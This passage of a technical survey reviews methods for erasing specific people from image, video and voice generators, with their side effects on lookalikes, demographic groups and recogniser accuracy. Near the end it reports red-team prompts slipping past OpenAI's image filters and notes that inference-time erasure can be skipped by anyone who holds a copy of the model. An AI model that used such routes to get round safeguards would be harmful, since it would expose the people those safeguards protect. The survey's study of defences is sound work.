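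CARE's results also depended on the choice of anchors. With anchors closely related to Bruce Lee, the CLIP score was 22.9, compared with 17.2 for the usual set, and Tom Cruise's pictures changed more, with an FID of 9.98 instead of 6.53. If the anchors are too much like the target, CARE treats the features that identify the target as shared and leaves them in, so the people who most need protection are the least suitable anchors.

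### Two people in one picture

A user may ask for a picture of the target with an associate, such as Elon Musk shaking hands with somebody. An edit that works well on separate portraits can still spoil this picture, because the model processes both names in the same layers at the same time. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from March 2026, presents a method meant to limit the removal to the part of the picture where the target would be.

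The method begins by looking for neighbours of the target among Wikipedia titles. It changes the keys and values with a matrix that takes out the target's directions and then puts back the part that the neighbours share:

$$P=I-\beta P_F+\gamma P_N P_F$$

Here $P_F$ picks out the target's directions and $P_N$ the neighbours', while $\beta$ sets how much to remove and $\gamma$ how much to restore. At each denoising step, the program then makes a trial pass to find the patches that still attend to the target's name. It weakens the attention in those patches and sets the image features to zero in the ones with the strongest traces. It processes the rest of the picture as usual.

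The researchers removed three celebrities, one at a time, and generated pictures from the prompt "an image of [target] and [another celebrity]". Each cell below gives the share of pictures in which the GIPHY detector found the target, followed by the share in which it found the other person.

| Method | Anna Kendrick removed | Elon Musk removed | Bill Clinton removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 10.0% / 78.0% | 0.0% / 70.7% | 8.0% / 65.3% |
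| UCE | 0.0% / 58.0% | 2.0% / 56.7% | 0.0% / 58.7% |
| SLD | 0.0% / 93.3% | 3.3% / 92.0% | 2.7% / 94.7% |
| GLoCE | 1.3% / 94.7% | 0.7% / 95.3% | 0.0% / 95.3% |
| Neighbour-aware erasure | 0.0% / 94.0% | 0.0% / 93.3% | 1.3% / 96.7% |

MACE and UCE lost the other person in a fifth to nearly half of the pictures, even though MACE protects other people well in portraits. A method can therefore score well on the standard celebrity test and still lose someone who shares the frame with the removed person. The three methods at the bottom of the table did much better. The new one and GLoCE are practically tied, since the percentages suggest about 150 pictures per cell, so a two-point difference is only three pictures. SLD, a 2023 method that steers the denoising away from unwanted content without editing any weights, is close behind.

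This test doesn't involve people who resemble the target. The evidence that the method preserves neighbours comes from flowers and dogs. For example, after the Chesapeake Bay retriever was removed, a classifier recognised other breeds in 79.1% of pictures, compared with 42.6% when MACE was used for the removal. The search for neighbours also discards titles with few Wikipedia page views, so it would probably miss a private person who shares Clinton's name.

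Removing one person could also change how someone pictured with them looks. Saha and colleagues found that after an edit removes an object, its attributes more often end up on something else. In one of their examples, the edit removes a blue couch and the potted plant beside it turns blue. Nobody seems to have checked whether a removed person's hair or clothes move to the person next to them.

Generators that take photographs as input have an advantage here because they can encode each face separately. Shi and colleagues tested their edited encoder in FastComposer, a generator that combines people from several photographs, and show pictures in which it changes one person and preserves the other. These examples show that the edit can be selective, but not how often it is.

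### People who only look alike

A woman with Newton's face but a different name and job is fairly safe from an edit that targets Newton's name. Her difficulties start with generators that accept photographs, where the developer has to remove a region of face space and she may be inside it. The number of such people depends on how widely the developer draws the region. If a recogniser's match threshold sets the edge, a rough estimate is

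$$\text{expected lookalikes}=\text{population}\times\text{false match rate}$$

At a false match rate of one in a million, the recogniser would match about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people to Newton. An edit that redirected every face matched to her would also redirect theirs.

The figure is only illustrative. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the same calculation gives 800,000 people. The real number also depends on the photographs and on who is in the population, since false matches are more common in some groups than in others, and relatives look more alike than strangers. A stricter threshold would falsely match fewer people, but it would also miss more of Newton's own photographs, such as old or badly lit ones.

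The usual tests can't detect this problem because they include too few people. If one person in a million would pass for the target, a group of 100 retained celebrities contains on average 0.0001 such people, and a researcher would need about a million people to expect even one. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* comes closest to a test so far. It used celebrities who are especially easy to confuse, some of whom may have been the same person under two labels. Ordinary lookalikes, who are neither famous nor related to the target, remain almost untested.

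Collecting suitable people wouldn't be enough, because the recogniser can't be used to judge the results. Suppose a lookalike uploads her own photograph to the edited generator and gets back an accurate portrait of herself, which the recogniser identifies as Newton. The usual measure of removal would count this as a failure, even though the lookalike got exactly the picture she wanted. It could be a real failure if a stranger had uploaded the lookalike's photograph to get a picture of Newton. Judges who know both women might be able to tell which of them a portrait shows, but the generator receives the same photograph in both cases, so they couldn't make it treat the two uploads differently.

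## Does removing individuals change how groups of people are shown?

Removing Thandiwe Newton from an image generator could change pictures of other people. Newton is a Black British woman, and the generator's representation of her face overlaps with its representations of Black women, British women and people in general. If an edit disturbs the shared part, a user who asks for "a nurse on a night shift" may get a slightly different range of nurses.

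### Why identity and group are hard to separate

Sex, age and ancestry help a face recogniser tell people apart, so its embeddings tend to include information about them. *Beyond Identity* (2020) tested whether a program could predict 113 attributes from embeddings made by two recognisers, FaceNet and ArcFace. It cites earlier work showing that embeddings contain demographic information, and its own tests found that the most predictable attributes include some that change between photographs, which recognisers are trained to ignore. Arc2Face generates faces from ArcFace embeddings, so an edit that moves a person's embedding can easily change their apparent age or ancestry too.

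NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that face recognisers confuse two people born in the same part of the world far more often than two people born in distant parts. This suggests that faces from one group lie fairly close together in the embedding space. When a developer removes a region of that space, the strangers inside it will mostly share the target person's sex and ancestry.

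Names carry similar information. CLIP learned what names mean from captioned pictures, and the people called Thandiwe in those pictures are mostly Black women, because the name comes from southern Africa. A user who asks for a picture of a fictional person called Thandiwe will therefore probably get a Black woman. Some of what the text encoder stores under "Thandiwe Newton" is about Black women as a group, and an edit that changes everything stored there changes that part too.

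### When the replacement belongs to another group

An edit can replace a Black woman such as Newton with a white man. This is a risk for the many methods that use "a person" as the replacement, because Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" tend to resemble its pictures of men and of white people. Using "a woman" would keep Newton's sex but not her ancestry. "A Black woman" would keep both, but the developer would have to assign a sex and an ethnicity to everyone who asked for removal, and some would dispute the label.

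Methods that start from a photograph have the same problem, but it is less visible. In IREU, for example, Shi and colleagues swap the target's face with a randomly chosen stranger's and use the difference between the two encodings to decide which way to move the target's encoding. If the stranger is an elderly white man, that difference includes age, sex and skin colour.

One such change would hardly matter to anyone except the user. But if a hundred Black actors asked for removal and the generator replaced most of them with white faces, its pictures of film premieres and award ceremonies would show fewer Black people.

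### What EMMA found about "a person"

Wei and colleagues tested whether removing a celebrity changes pictures from prompts that name nobody. They generated pictures in matched sets. One set starts from "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and repeats the sentence with "a woman" and "a man". Another repeats it with "a White person", "a Black person" and "an Asian person". The bias score compares the neutral pictures with the others:

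$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(x_i,r_i)-s(x_i,a_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a neutral picture, $r_i$ is the matching picture of the reference group, $a_i$ is the matching picture of the comparison group, and $s$ measures how similar two pictures are. The reference groups are men and white people, because the neutral pictures resembled those groups most. A positive score means pictures of "a person" look more like the reference group than like the comparison group.

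The test covered the removal of ten celebrities and used 15 sets of prompts for gender and ten for ethnicity, with ten pictures per prompt. The researchers measured similarity with CLIP, which responds to what a picture shows, and SSIM, which compares visual structure. Each cell below gives the CLIP score and then the SSIM score. FMN (Forget-Me-Not), which weakens the model's attention to a name, was the only method tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

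| Model | Men over women | White over Black people | White over Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.005 / 0.051 | 0.031 / 0.051 | 0.021 / 0.026 |
| After CA | 0.006 / 0.015 | 0.039 / 0.054 | 0.028 / 0.022 |
| After ESD | 0.012 / 0.047 | 0.024 / 0.037 | 0.017 / 0.005 |
| After UCE | 0.002 / 0.046 | 0.031 / 0.038 | 0.018 / 0.023 |
| After MACE | 0.010 / 0.057 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.020 / 0.022 |
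| Unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.009 / 0.034 | 0.052 / 0.105 | 0.067 / 0.126 |
| After FMN | 0.001 / −0.005 | 0.035 / 0.006 | 0.042 / 0.004 |

The preference for men, as measured with CLIP, more than doubled after ESD, doubled after MACE and fell by more than half after UCE. Some scores for Black and Asian people rose and others fell.

Wei and colleagues write that ESD "consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias", but their figures support only the claim about gender. They also ran the test after removing objects, art styles, unsafe content and logos. In all five kinds of removal, ESD's CLIP score for Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028. Its CLIP score for Asian people fell in two and stayed at 0.021 in the other three. The SSIM scores for both groups fell in all five.

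### Do changes this small mean anything?

ESD's results are probably weak evidence that removing individuals in particular changes how groups of people are shown. Its gender score rose to 0.012 after it removed celebrities, but also rose to 0.014 after it removed objects such as bicycles and to 0.012 after it removed logos, so the rise doesn't seem to depend on removing a person.

When Wei and colleagues used FMN to remove objects, the objects still appeared in 94% of pictures, compared with 93% before the edit. Yet the CLIP bias score for Asian people fell from 0.067 to 0.038, an apparent improvement larger than any change in the celebrity results. The same edit reduced the detector's recognition of unrelated objects from 93% to 75%, so the bias score may have improved because the pictures got worse.

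The bias score can fall without the model becoming less biased. It subtracts one similarity from another, so it shrinks whenever the model stops distinguishing between the two groups. A model that drew only grey squares would score zero and appear unbiased. ESD's lower scores for ethnicity could mean that pictures of "a person" have become less white, or that "an Asian person" and "a White person" now produce more similar pictures, which would be worse for both groups.

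The two similarity measures also give conflicting results. After ESD, the preference for men rose when measured with CLIP but fell when measured with SSIM. It rose on both measures only after MACE. The researchers tried a third measure, DreamSim, but dropped it because its results were inconsistent with the other two.

These results have no margins of error, so the effect of chance has to be guessed. If the score for a single matched set typically differs from the average by 0.05, the average over the 150 gender sets has a standard error of about 0.004. The rise from 0.005 to 0.012 after ESD is 0.007, less than twice that error. Averaging over ten edited models reduces the error in the edited score, but the unedited score comes from one model's pictures, and every comparison uses it.

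Moving from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 raises the CLIP score by 0.021 for Black people and by 0.046 for Asian people. No edit to version 1.4 in the celebrity test changes either score by more than 0.008. A developer worried about these ethnic biases would therefore gain more from choosing the right base model than from choosing among the edits. This is not true of gender, where the two versions differ by only 0.004.

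Wei and colleagues object that small averages can hide obvious changes. In one of their examples, ESD has removed cats from the model, and the prompt asks for two people riding an elephant among bushes. The riders clearly look more like the men in the matching picture than like the women, but the two similarity scores differ only slightly. This is a fair objection and a good reason to replace the measure. Counting how many riders look like women would be easier to interpret than a difference of 0.007 between two similarity scores.

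They also suggest that longer training shifts bias more, since ESD and CA train for more steps than the other methods. The celebrity results don't fit this explanation well, because FMN moved all three CLIP scores further than any other method despite training for only 35 steps, compared with 200 for ESD.

### Recognisers make more mistakes with some groups

Tests of whether a person has been removed, and whether others remain, rely on face recognition, which is less accurate for some groups. In 2019, NIST found that most of the algorithms it examined had unequal error rates across groups. Some developers have since reduced the gaps, but large ones remain.

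In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures false matches by comparing high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. For one algorithm in the 2025 slides, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives rates for men aged 20 to 35 alone that range from 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,600, depending on where they were born.

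These differences matter when a developer uses a match threshold to decide which faces count as the target person. Among a million people from the person's own group, the algorithm would match about 14,000 strangers to a Nigerian woman over 65 and about 60 to a Polish man aged 20 to 35. If both asked to be removed, her edit would include more than 200 times as many strangers as his.

The figures come from algorithms that companies submitted to NIST and from visa-style portraits, so they don't carry over exactly to ArcFace or to generated pictures. In the slides, false matches are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the very young and the old, with exceptions. The size of the difference also depends on the recogniser. False matches among West African women were about four times as common as among eastern European women with one algorithm, and about 60 times as common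 with another.

High false match rates also make removal tests less reliable for these groups, because a successful removal can look like a failure and damage to a retained person can go unnoticed.

NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches. In a removal test, this would make the results for elderly Nigerian women more trustworthy, but the stricter threshold would reject more genuine matches for everybody. A developer could instead set a separate threshold for each group, but would again have to sort people into groups.

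Recognisers can also fail to match two pictures of the same person. This error varies much less between groups, and NIST links it strongly to photographic quality. Cameras often underexpose dark skin, for example, and overexpose fair skin. If a generator draws dark-skinned people in poor light, their portraits may fail verification even when the likeness is good. A target person would then seem to have been removed, and a retained person's likeness would seem damaged.

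Age causes similar failures. Grother reports that one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when it searched for them ten years after they were photographed in their early teens. If a former child star asked for removal, the model might pass the test only because the reference photographs were old.

Human judges don't fully solve the problem. Grother notes that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the faces belong to a group the person seldom sees. A panel of judges would need members familiar with faces from the group in question.

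### Who is on the test lists

The standard celebrity test includes very few people from some parts of the world. Judging by public biographies, the 100 celebrities it erases include about a dozen Black people, among them Barack Obama, Rihanna and Idris Elba, but nobody of mainly East Asian descent. The 100 it retains include four people of mainly East Asian descent: Bruce Lee, Jackie Chan, George Takei and Kim Jong Un. All four are men, so neither list contains an East Asian woman.

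The shorter versions of the test are even narrower. The ten-person version removes eight women and two men, nearly all of them white actors. TEA's published celebrity results cover only those ten people, so they provide almost no evidence about anyone else.

Serious damage to a small group would be hard to see in the average for retained people. If Lee, Chan, Takei and Kim all became unrecognisable, $Acc_s$ would fall by at most four percentage points. MACE lowered it by about nine points when it removed 100 people. That loss could have been spread evenly or could have included all four men, and the published average doesn't show which. Researchers could find out by reporting results for each person, since they have already generated the pictures.

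The lists are unrepresentative partly because the selection rule excludes people whom the model or the detector handles badly. These may be the people an edit is most likely to harm. *SELECT* uses the same rule, so the imbalance carries over into newer work.

EMMA's list of 50 celebrities is better. Wei and colleagues picked 300 names at random from the detector's list, discarded the people Stable Diffusion couldn't draw reliably, and chose the final 50 by hand to balance gender and ethnicity. The final list has 27 men and 23 women, including Lucy Liu, Shah Rukh Khan and Serena Williams. But everyone on it is famous enough for the model to draw well, and the main results average over all 50.

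### Groups the model has hardly seen

A generator may have learned what a small group looks like mainly from a few famous members. Removing those people might also erase much of what it learned about the group's appearance. EMMA's bias test can't show whether this happens, because its ethnic categories are as broad as "Asian". The standard celebrity test removes up to 100 people but doesn't measure how the model draws unnamed members of their groups.

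A simplified calculation shows how the damage could build up. Suppose each famous member's encoded name has length 1 and overlaps by $s$ with the encoded word for the group, and that the rest of the name is unique to that person. A developer makes the smallest change to a cross-attention matrix that gives $K$ of these names the output for "a person", and protects nothing else. If "a person" has no overlap with any of the names, the share of the group's distinctive output that survives is

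$$f=\frac{1-s^2}{1+(K-1)\,s^2}$$

This share is the same for the group word itself and for a famous member whom nobody asked to remove.

| People removed | Survives if the overlap is 0.2 | Survives if the overlap is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | 83% | 26% |
| 10 | 71% | 15% |

The overlap with any one celebrity's name is probably small for a group that appears in millions of captions, but it could be much larger for a group represented in the training data mostly by a few stars. The calculation leaves out everything else in the model, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show why removing people one at a time could miss the problem.

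They also suggest a remedy, which is to add the group word to the list of protected names. The simplest edit then leaves both the word and the remaining members unchanged, but puts names that aren't on the list at some extra risk. Adding a few dozen entries, such as "a Samoan woman" or "a Korean man", would take almost no extra work.

One of EMMA's sample results suggests the worry is reasonable. After ESD or UCE removed Aziz Ansari, an American comedian whose parents came from India, the model drew worse pictures of Jackie Chan, whom Wei and colleagues had listed as a similar celebrity. The two men don't look alike or have similar careers, apart from a history of comedy, so the model may have linked them through a broad idea of Asian men. But this is one pair and a few pictures, and ESD and UCE also worsen pictures of retained people who have no obvious connection to the target.

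A proper experiment would compare groups that appear often in the training data with groups that appear rarely. For each group, the researchers would remove one, three, five and then ten of its best-known members from the model, and repeat this with different selections of members. After each edit, they would generate pictures of unnamed members, of famous members who remain, and of people in ordinary scenes with no group mentioned in the prompt. Judges from the group, who wouldn't know which model made which picture, would decide whether the people look like plausible members. The researchers would also measure how much the faces vary, because a model could still draw Samoan women but give them all nearly the same face.

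The experiment would need two controls. In one, the researchers would remove the same number of people from an unrelated group, with similar numbers of training pictures each. In the other, they would run the same editing code but map each name to itself, to detect any change caused by the software alone. If the worry is justified, pictures of the rarely seen groups should change more with each removal, and more than in either control.

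Detecting small changes also takes many pictures. If about half of the original model's pictures show women, for example, detecting a change of five percentage points takes about 1,600 pictures from each model. With 150 pictures from each, the researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 16 points or more.

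## Does removal work for video and voice?

An edit that removes Thandiwe Newton from a video model has to work in every frame, including those where she turns her head or walks into different light. If she still appears in one frame of an 81-frame clip, anyone can pause there and take a screenshot. Changing her face may not be enough, since people can sometimes recognise someone they know from a walk or a gesture. Some newer generators, such as Google's Veo 3, also produce speech, so a clip could combine a stranger's face with Newton's voice.

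Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, point out that the unwanted subject of a video takes shape gradually and varies across frames and denoising steps. An edit of fixed strength may miss it in some places and cause blur or jitter in others. Averages over a whole clip can hide such misses, so *FADE* also measures how far the worst frame lies above the average:

$$\text{gap}=\max_f s_f-\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_f$$

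Here $s_f$ is a detector's confidence that the target appears in frame $f$, and $F$ is the number of frames. If Newton were clearly visible in one of 81 frames and absent from the rest, the average would be about 0.01 and the gap about 0.99.

There is much less evidence for video and voice than for still images. At least six teams have run the standard celebrity test for images, which removes up to 100 people and checks 100 others. Most video tests remove only five public figures, as in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), which uses the generator Wan2.2. The largest removes 30 people and checks ten others. All of the video tests use typed names and silent clips, so they can't show what happens when a user uploads a photograph, or whether a generator still produces a removed person's voice.

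### Five public figures, one at a time

*T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts ESD, the image method that trains a model away from a name. The video models it edits predict a "velocity", from which the noise can be calculated, so the training target is ESD's with velocities in place of noise predictions. Training changes only small adapters inserted after each attention layer.

Training on the name alone isn't enough, because video generators usually work from long, detailed prompts. A model that had unlearned "beagle dog" could still generate one when the prompt was "a beagle dog running on a grassy lawn". Ye and colleagues therefore have a language model write detailed scene descriptions that include the target, and train on those. In a test on removing nudity, 51% of frames still contained nudity when they skipped this step, compared with 13% for the full method.

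Training on whole scenes can damage the lawn as well as the dog. To limit this, the method finds the patches of video that attend to the target's name, marks them in a mask $M$, and penalises anything the adapters do elsewhere:

$$\mathcal L_{loc}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|o^l\odot(1-M)\big\|^2$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $o^l$ is the adapter's output in layer $l$. A last term, $\mathcal L_{pre}$, keeps the model's predictions unchanged for one related concept (for a face, another person). The full loss is $\mathcal L_{unlearn}+\alpha\mathcal L_{loc}+\beta\mathcal L_{pre}$, where $\mathcal L_{unlearn}$ is the squared distance from the training target above.

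The researchers removed Angela Merkel, Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Queen Elizabeth, one at a time, from two sizes of CogVideoX and from Tencent's HunyuanVideo. For each person, they generated 17-frame clips from 30 prompts and used ArcFace to compare the faces with the real person's. The table gives the similarity before and after each removal. The "before" figures for the other four people are averages of their scores in the unedited model.

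| Person removed | CogVideoX-2B, target | CogVideoX-2B, other four | CogVideoX-5B, target | CogVideoX-5B, other four | HunyuanVideo, target | HunyuanVideo, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | 0.27 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.13 | 0.45 → 0.39 |
| Obama | 0.26 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.44 → 0.11 | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.09 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| Trump | 0.26 → 0.13 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.12 | 0.39 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.36 |
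| Biden | 0.24 → 0.10 | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.08 | 0.40 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.42 |
| Elizabeth | 0.26 → 0.05 | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.47 → 0.09 | 0.36 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.18 | 0.39 → 0.35 |
| Average | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.12 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.41 → 0.38 |

The smallest model produced little likeness of these people even before removal. Its starting ArcFace score was 0.26, about what a lookalike scores in photographs. The other two models started near 0.4, roughly the borderline between a lookalike and the same person.

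On CogVideoX-5B, removing one person lowered the other four people's scores to lookalike level as well. Removing Biden did the most damage, lowering the others' scores from 0.40 to 0.15.

HunyuanVideo seems to do much better, probably because Ye and colleagues treated it differently, though they credit the model's robustness. They used $\mathcal L_{pre}$ only on HunyuanVideo, to protect one of the four people whose faces they then tested, and they set the removal strength $\eta$ to 5 instead of 7. They also found that without that protection HunyuanVideo was especially prone to forgetting related concepts, which is hard to reconcile with natural robustness. Removing Biden was the one case where the other four didn't change at all, and his own score fell only to 0.30.

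### Steering each clip

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, leave the model's weights alone. Their program drops each word from the prompt in turn and checks whether the rest moves away from the target's name. If it does, the program treats that word as a trigger and strips the target's direction out of its encoding. During denoising, it also pushes the clip away from whatever the name would contribute:

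$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z)+w\Big(\big[\epsilon(z,p')-\epsilon(z)\big]-\mu\big[\epsilon(z,e)-\epsilon(z)\big]\Big)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy clip, $p'$ the adjusted prompt, $e$ the target's name and $w$ the usual guidance strength. The strength of the push, $\mu$, grows as denoising proceeds. It is the same for every frame, which keeps the motion smooth but means the method can't push harder in a frame where the target's face is reappearing.

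Xu and colleagues tested their method on five celebrities, including Angelina Jolie and Elon Musk, using AnimateDiff, which turns Stable Diffusion 1.5 into a video generator. The GIPHY detector's recognition rate for the removed person fell from 59.6% to 5.0%. The rate for other celebrities fell from 63.3% to 48.3%, a relative drop of almost a quarter. They note that the method changes the target's facial features and preserves the motion and background. This is useful to someone who wants the same scene with a different person, but it would also preserve a recognisable walk.

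Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EraseSAE*, steer only the part of the picture where the person appears. They train a sparse autoencoder on the video model's activations, as Shivam and colleagues did with a text encoder's, and give each of five public figures a separate group of features. At every denoising step, the target's features show which patches to steer away from the target.

On CogVideoX-5B, EraseSAE reduced the detector's recognition of removed people from 63.4% of cases to 8.0%, compared with 25.0% for VideoEraser. The detector recognised the other four people in 58.6% of cases with EraseSAE and 52.1% with VideoEraser. On HunyuanVideo, the detector still recognised removed people in 19.2% of cases after EraseSAE was applied.

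The other four people had an advantage because the autoencoder had learned a group of features for each of them, and the method chose the target's features by contrast with theirs. Even so, about a quarter of the response in a typical person's features came from clips of the other four. Someone outside the group could easily fare worse.

Wang and colleagues call their erasure permanent, but the correction runs while the model makes a clip, so a user with a copy of the model could skip it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method, which they say resists attempts to recover removed concepts when the protected pipeline "remains intact".

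### Changing the weights, frame by frame

An edit to the weights stays in any copy of the model that the developer hands out. Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, calculate one from five pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted element, such as "a naked woman with blonde hair" and "a woman with blonde hair". They average the differences inside the model to get a direction $r$, and then take that direction out of a weight matrix. In its simplest form the edit is

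$$W'=W\Big(I-\lambda\,\frac{r\,r^\top}{\|r\|^2}\Big)$$

The full version first discards the parts of $r$ that also appear with neutral prompts. Facchiano and colleagues aimed it at pornography, gore, racism and copyrighted material. These are much broader targets than one person's face, and the evidence that it works on faces is poor. The FADE paper tested it by trying to remove 30 celebrities from the video generator Wan2.1, and most remained recognisable.

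FADE itself begins with a calculated edit much like UCE. It then trains a small adapter for each target, with a gate that varies the adapter's strength from frame to frame and from one denoising step to the next. To stop a face from resurfacing, part of the training looks only at the worst frames:

$$\mathcal L_{leak}=\frac1k\sum_{f\in\text{worst }k}\delta_f$$

The error $\delta_f$ is the distance between the model's prediction for frame $f$ and an ESD-style target, and $k$ is 3. With an average over all frames, low errors in several frames would offset a high error in one.

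This table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognised the 30 removed celebrities and ten others, checking every frame.

| Method | Removed people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Wan2.1 | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| Refusal vector | 60.3% | 71.2% |
| VideoEraser | 19.8% | 74.5% |
| FADE | 6.4% | 86.1% |

FADE does best on both measures, but its 6.4% is an average. The person could be recognisable throughout one clip in 16, or in about five frames of every 81-frame clip. The researchers measured the gap between the worst frame and the average only for objects. The frame-by-frame gate reduced that gap from 8.5 to 2.7 points while barely changing the average, so it may well help with faces too.

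FADE could have trouble with people who share part of a name. It switches on adapters based on the closest match between any word in the prompt and any word in a target's name. The researchers accept that "An English garden" can set off the adapter for the English springer, a breed of dog. A prompt for Bill Murray might set off Bill Clinton's adapter in the same way. Each adapter takes about four hours to train on one chip, or about 120 hours for the 30 celebrities.

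### Answering with a different voice

Many speech generators can copy a voice from a recording of about three seconds and use it to read any text. Engineers call this zero-shot speech synthesis because the model needs no earlier training on that speaker. Blocking names doesn't prevent this, because the user can supply a recording instead of a name, just as they can give some face generators a photograph.

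Deleting a speaker's recordings from the training data hardly reduces a model's ability to imitate their voice. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained VoiceBox, a speech model designed at Meta, on audiobooks, then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers. Given a sample of one of those ten, the original model produced speech with a similarity of 0.71 to the real voice, compared with 0.69 for the retrained model.

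Their own method, teacher-guided unlearning, uses the fact that VoiceBox picks a random voice when it receives text without a sample. The original model, acting as the teacher, reads a sentence in one of these random voices. A copy of the model then receives the same sentence along with a sample of the removed speaker, and learns to produce the teacher's version:

$$\theta^-(x^f,y)\approx\theta(y)$$

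Here $\theta$ is the original model, which acts as the teacher, $\theta^-$ is the edited copy, $x^f$ is the removed speaker's sample, and $y$ is the text. The teacher's voice changes each time, so the removed speaker gets no fixed replacement voice that could reveal the removal. Between these training steps, the copy trains as usual on all other speakers, and this training accounts for a fifth of the total loss.

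After the edit, the ten removed speakers had a similarity score of 0.17, about the same as two unrelated people. Other speakers' scores fell only from 0.65 to 0.63, and the model got 2.5% of their words wrong, up from 2.1%. Human listeners rated the removed speakers' similarity at 4.44 out of 5 before the edit and 1.28 afterwards. An older unlearning method also reduced the similarity score to 0.18, but it got 47% of the removed speakers' words wrong. The model had mostly learned to produce noise, much as ESD often produces portraits without a face.

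The retention result is more convincing than most for images, because the other speakers came from a separate collection that the edit had not used. The method also worked for one speaker who was not in the original training data, although it still needed recordings of that person.

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) reports much weaker results for teacher-guided unlearning on a newer model, F5-TTS. Similarity fell only from 0.66 to 0.51 for the removed speakers, and from 0.68 to 0.55 for other speakers. Training took 430 hours on two graphics cards. The difference could come from the model, the recordings or settings that suited VoiceBox better, but the first result may not carry over to other systems.

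Their alternative, TruS, needs no training and only one recording of the person. It compares the model's internal activation for that recording, $X$, with the average for 30 other speakers, $P$, and removes the direction in which they differ:

$$S=\frac{X-P}{\|X-P\|},\qquad X'=X-1.2\,(X\cdot S)\,S$$

It does this only in the layers and at the steps where the speaker stands out most. Similarity fell to 0.48 for speakers in the training data, and from 0.67 to 0.49 for ten speakers who weren't. If the two teams' scores are comparable, this leaves far more of the voice than removal from VoiceBox did, where similarity was 0.17.

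TruS has no measured effect on other speakers because it switches on only for people who have opted out, so Lee and colleagues repeat the unedited model's scores for everyone else. A service would first have to recognise whose voice a sample contains, which their experiments don't test. If it mistook one person for another, someone who had never asked for removal could hear a stranger's voice in place of their own. Kim and colleagues raise the same concern about people who sound like a removed speaker, but neither team tested soundalikes.

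## Is editing the model better than refusing the request?

TruS changes a voice only after a service has recognised whose voice it is, so it is partly a filter. Commercial image and video services mostly rely on filters alone. They leave the model able to draw Thandiwe Newton and try to catch requests and pictures that break their rules. Filtering is usually the better choice for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the filter's response can depend on who is asking and why, and the company can quickly undo a mistake. Editing makes more sense when other people will have copies of the weights, though the edit may not last.

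### OpenAI's opt-out

OpenAI used to try to keep public figures out of its generated images altogether. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes tests of whether the system refused prompts for public figures or rewrote them to leave the public figure out. Rewriting "Thandiwe Newton" as "a woman" serves the same purpose as choosing a replacement for her when editing the model, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

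The company relaxed this in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), GPT-4o could draw many public figures from a typed prompt, and OpenAI decided to allow this for adult public figures. It still tried to block erotic, hateful and some violent pictures, and photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Public figures who didn't want to appear could opt out. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that OpenAI didn't want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so it let anyone its models can depict decide for themselves.

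OpenAI hasn't explained how it enforces the opt-out list. The safeguards described in the addendum all operate outside the image model, by refusing a request or blocking a picture, so they presumably check the list.

OpenAI's current rules treat typed names and uploaded photographs differently. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A cartoon of Newton would probably be allowed, but a fake press photograph of her would not. For features that accept pictures or videos, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter and forbid reproducing anyone's likeness without express consent. On paper, this protects Newton's unknown cousin more than Newton, because a user has to upload the cousin's face to put it in a picture, but a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

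OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the current filters. A language model first checks the request. A second model, which interprets both text and pictures, then checks any uploaded photographs and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. With the main version of the model, 1.09% of them succeeded overall, and 1.64% succeeded in a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. The filters blocked another 23.9% of the prompts in that category, so about one in 16 of the prompts that needed blocking got through. The test didn't measure how well the filters protect people who have opted out.

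### Sora and permission in advance

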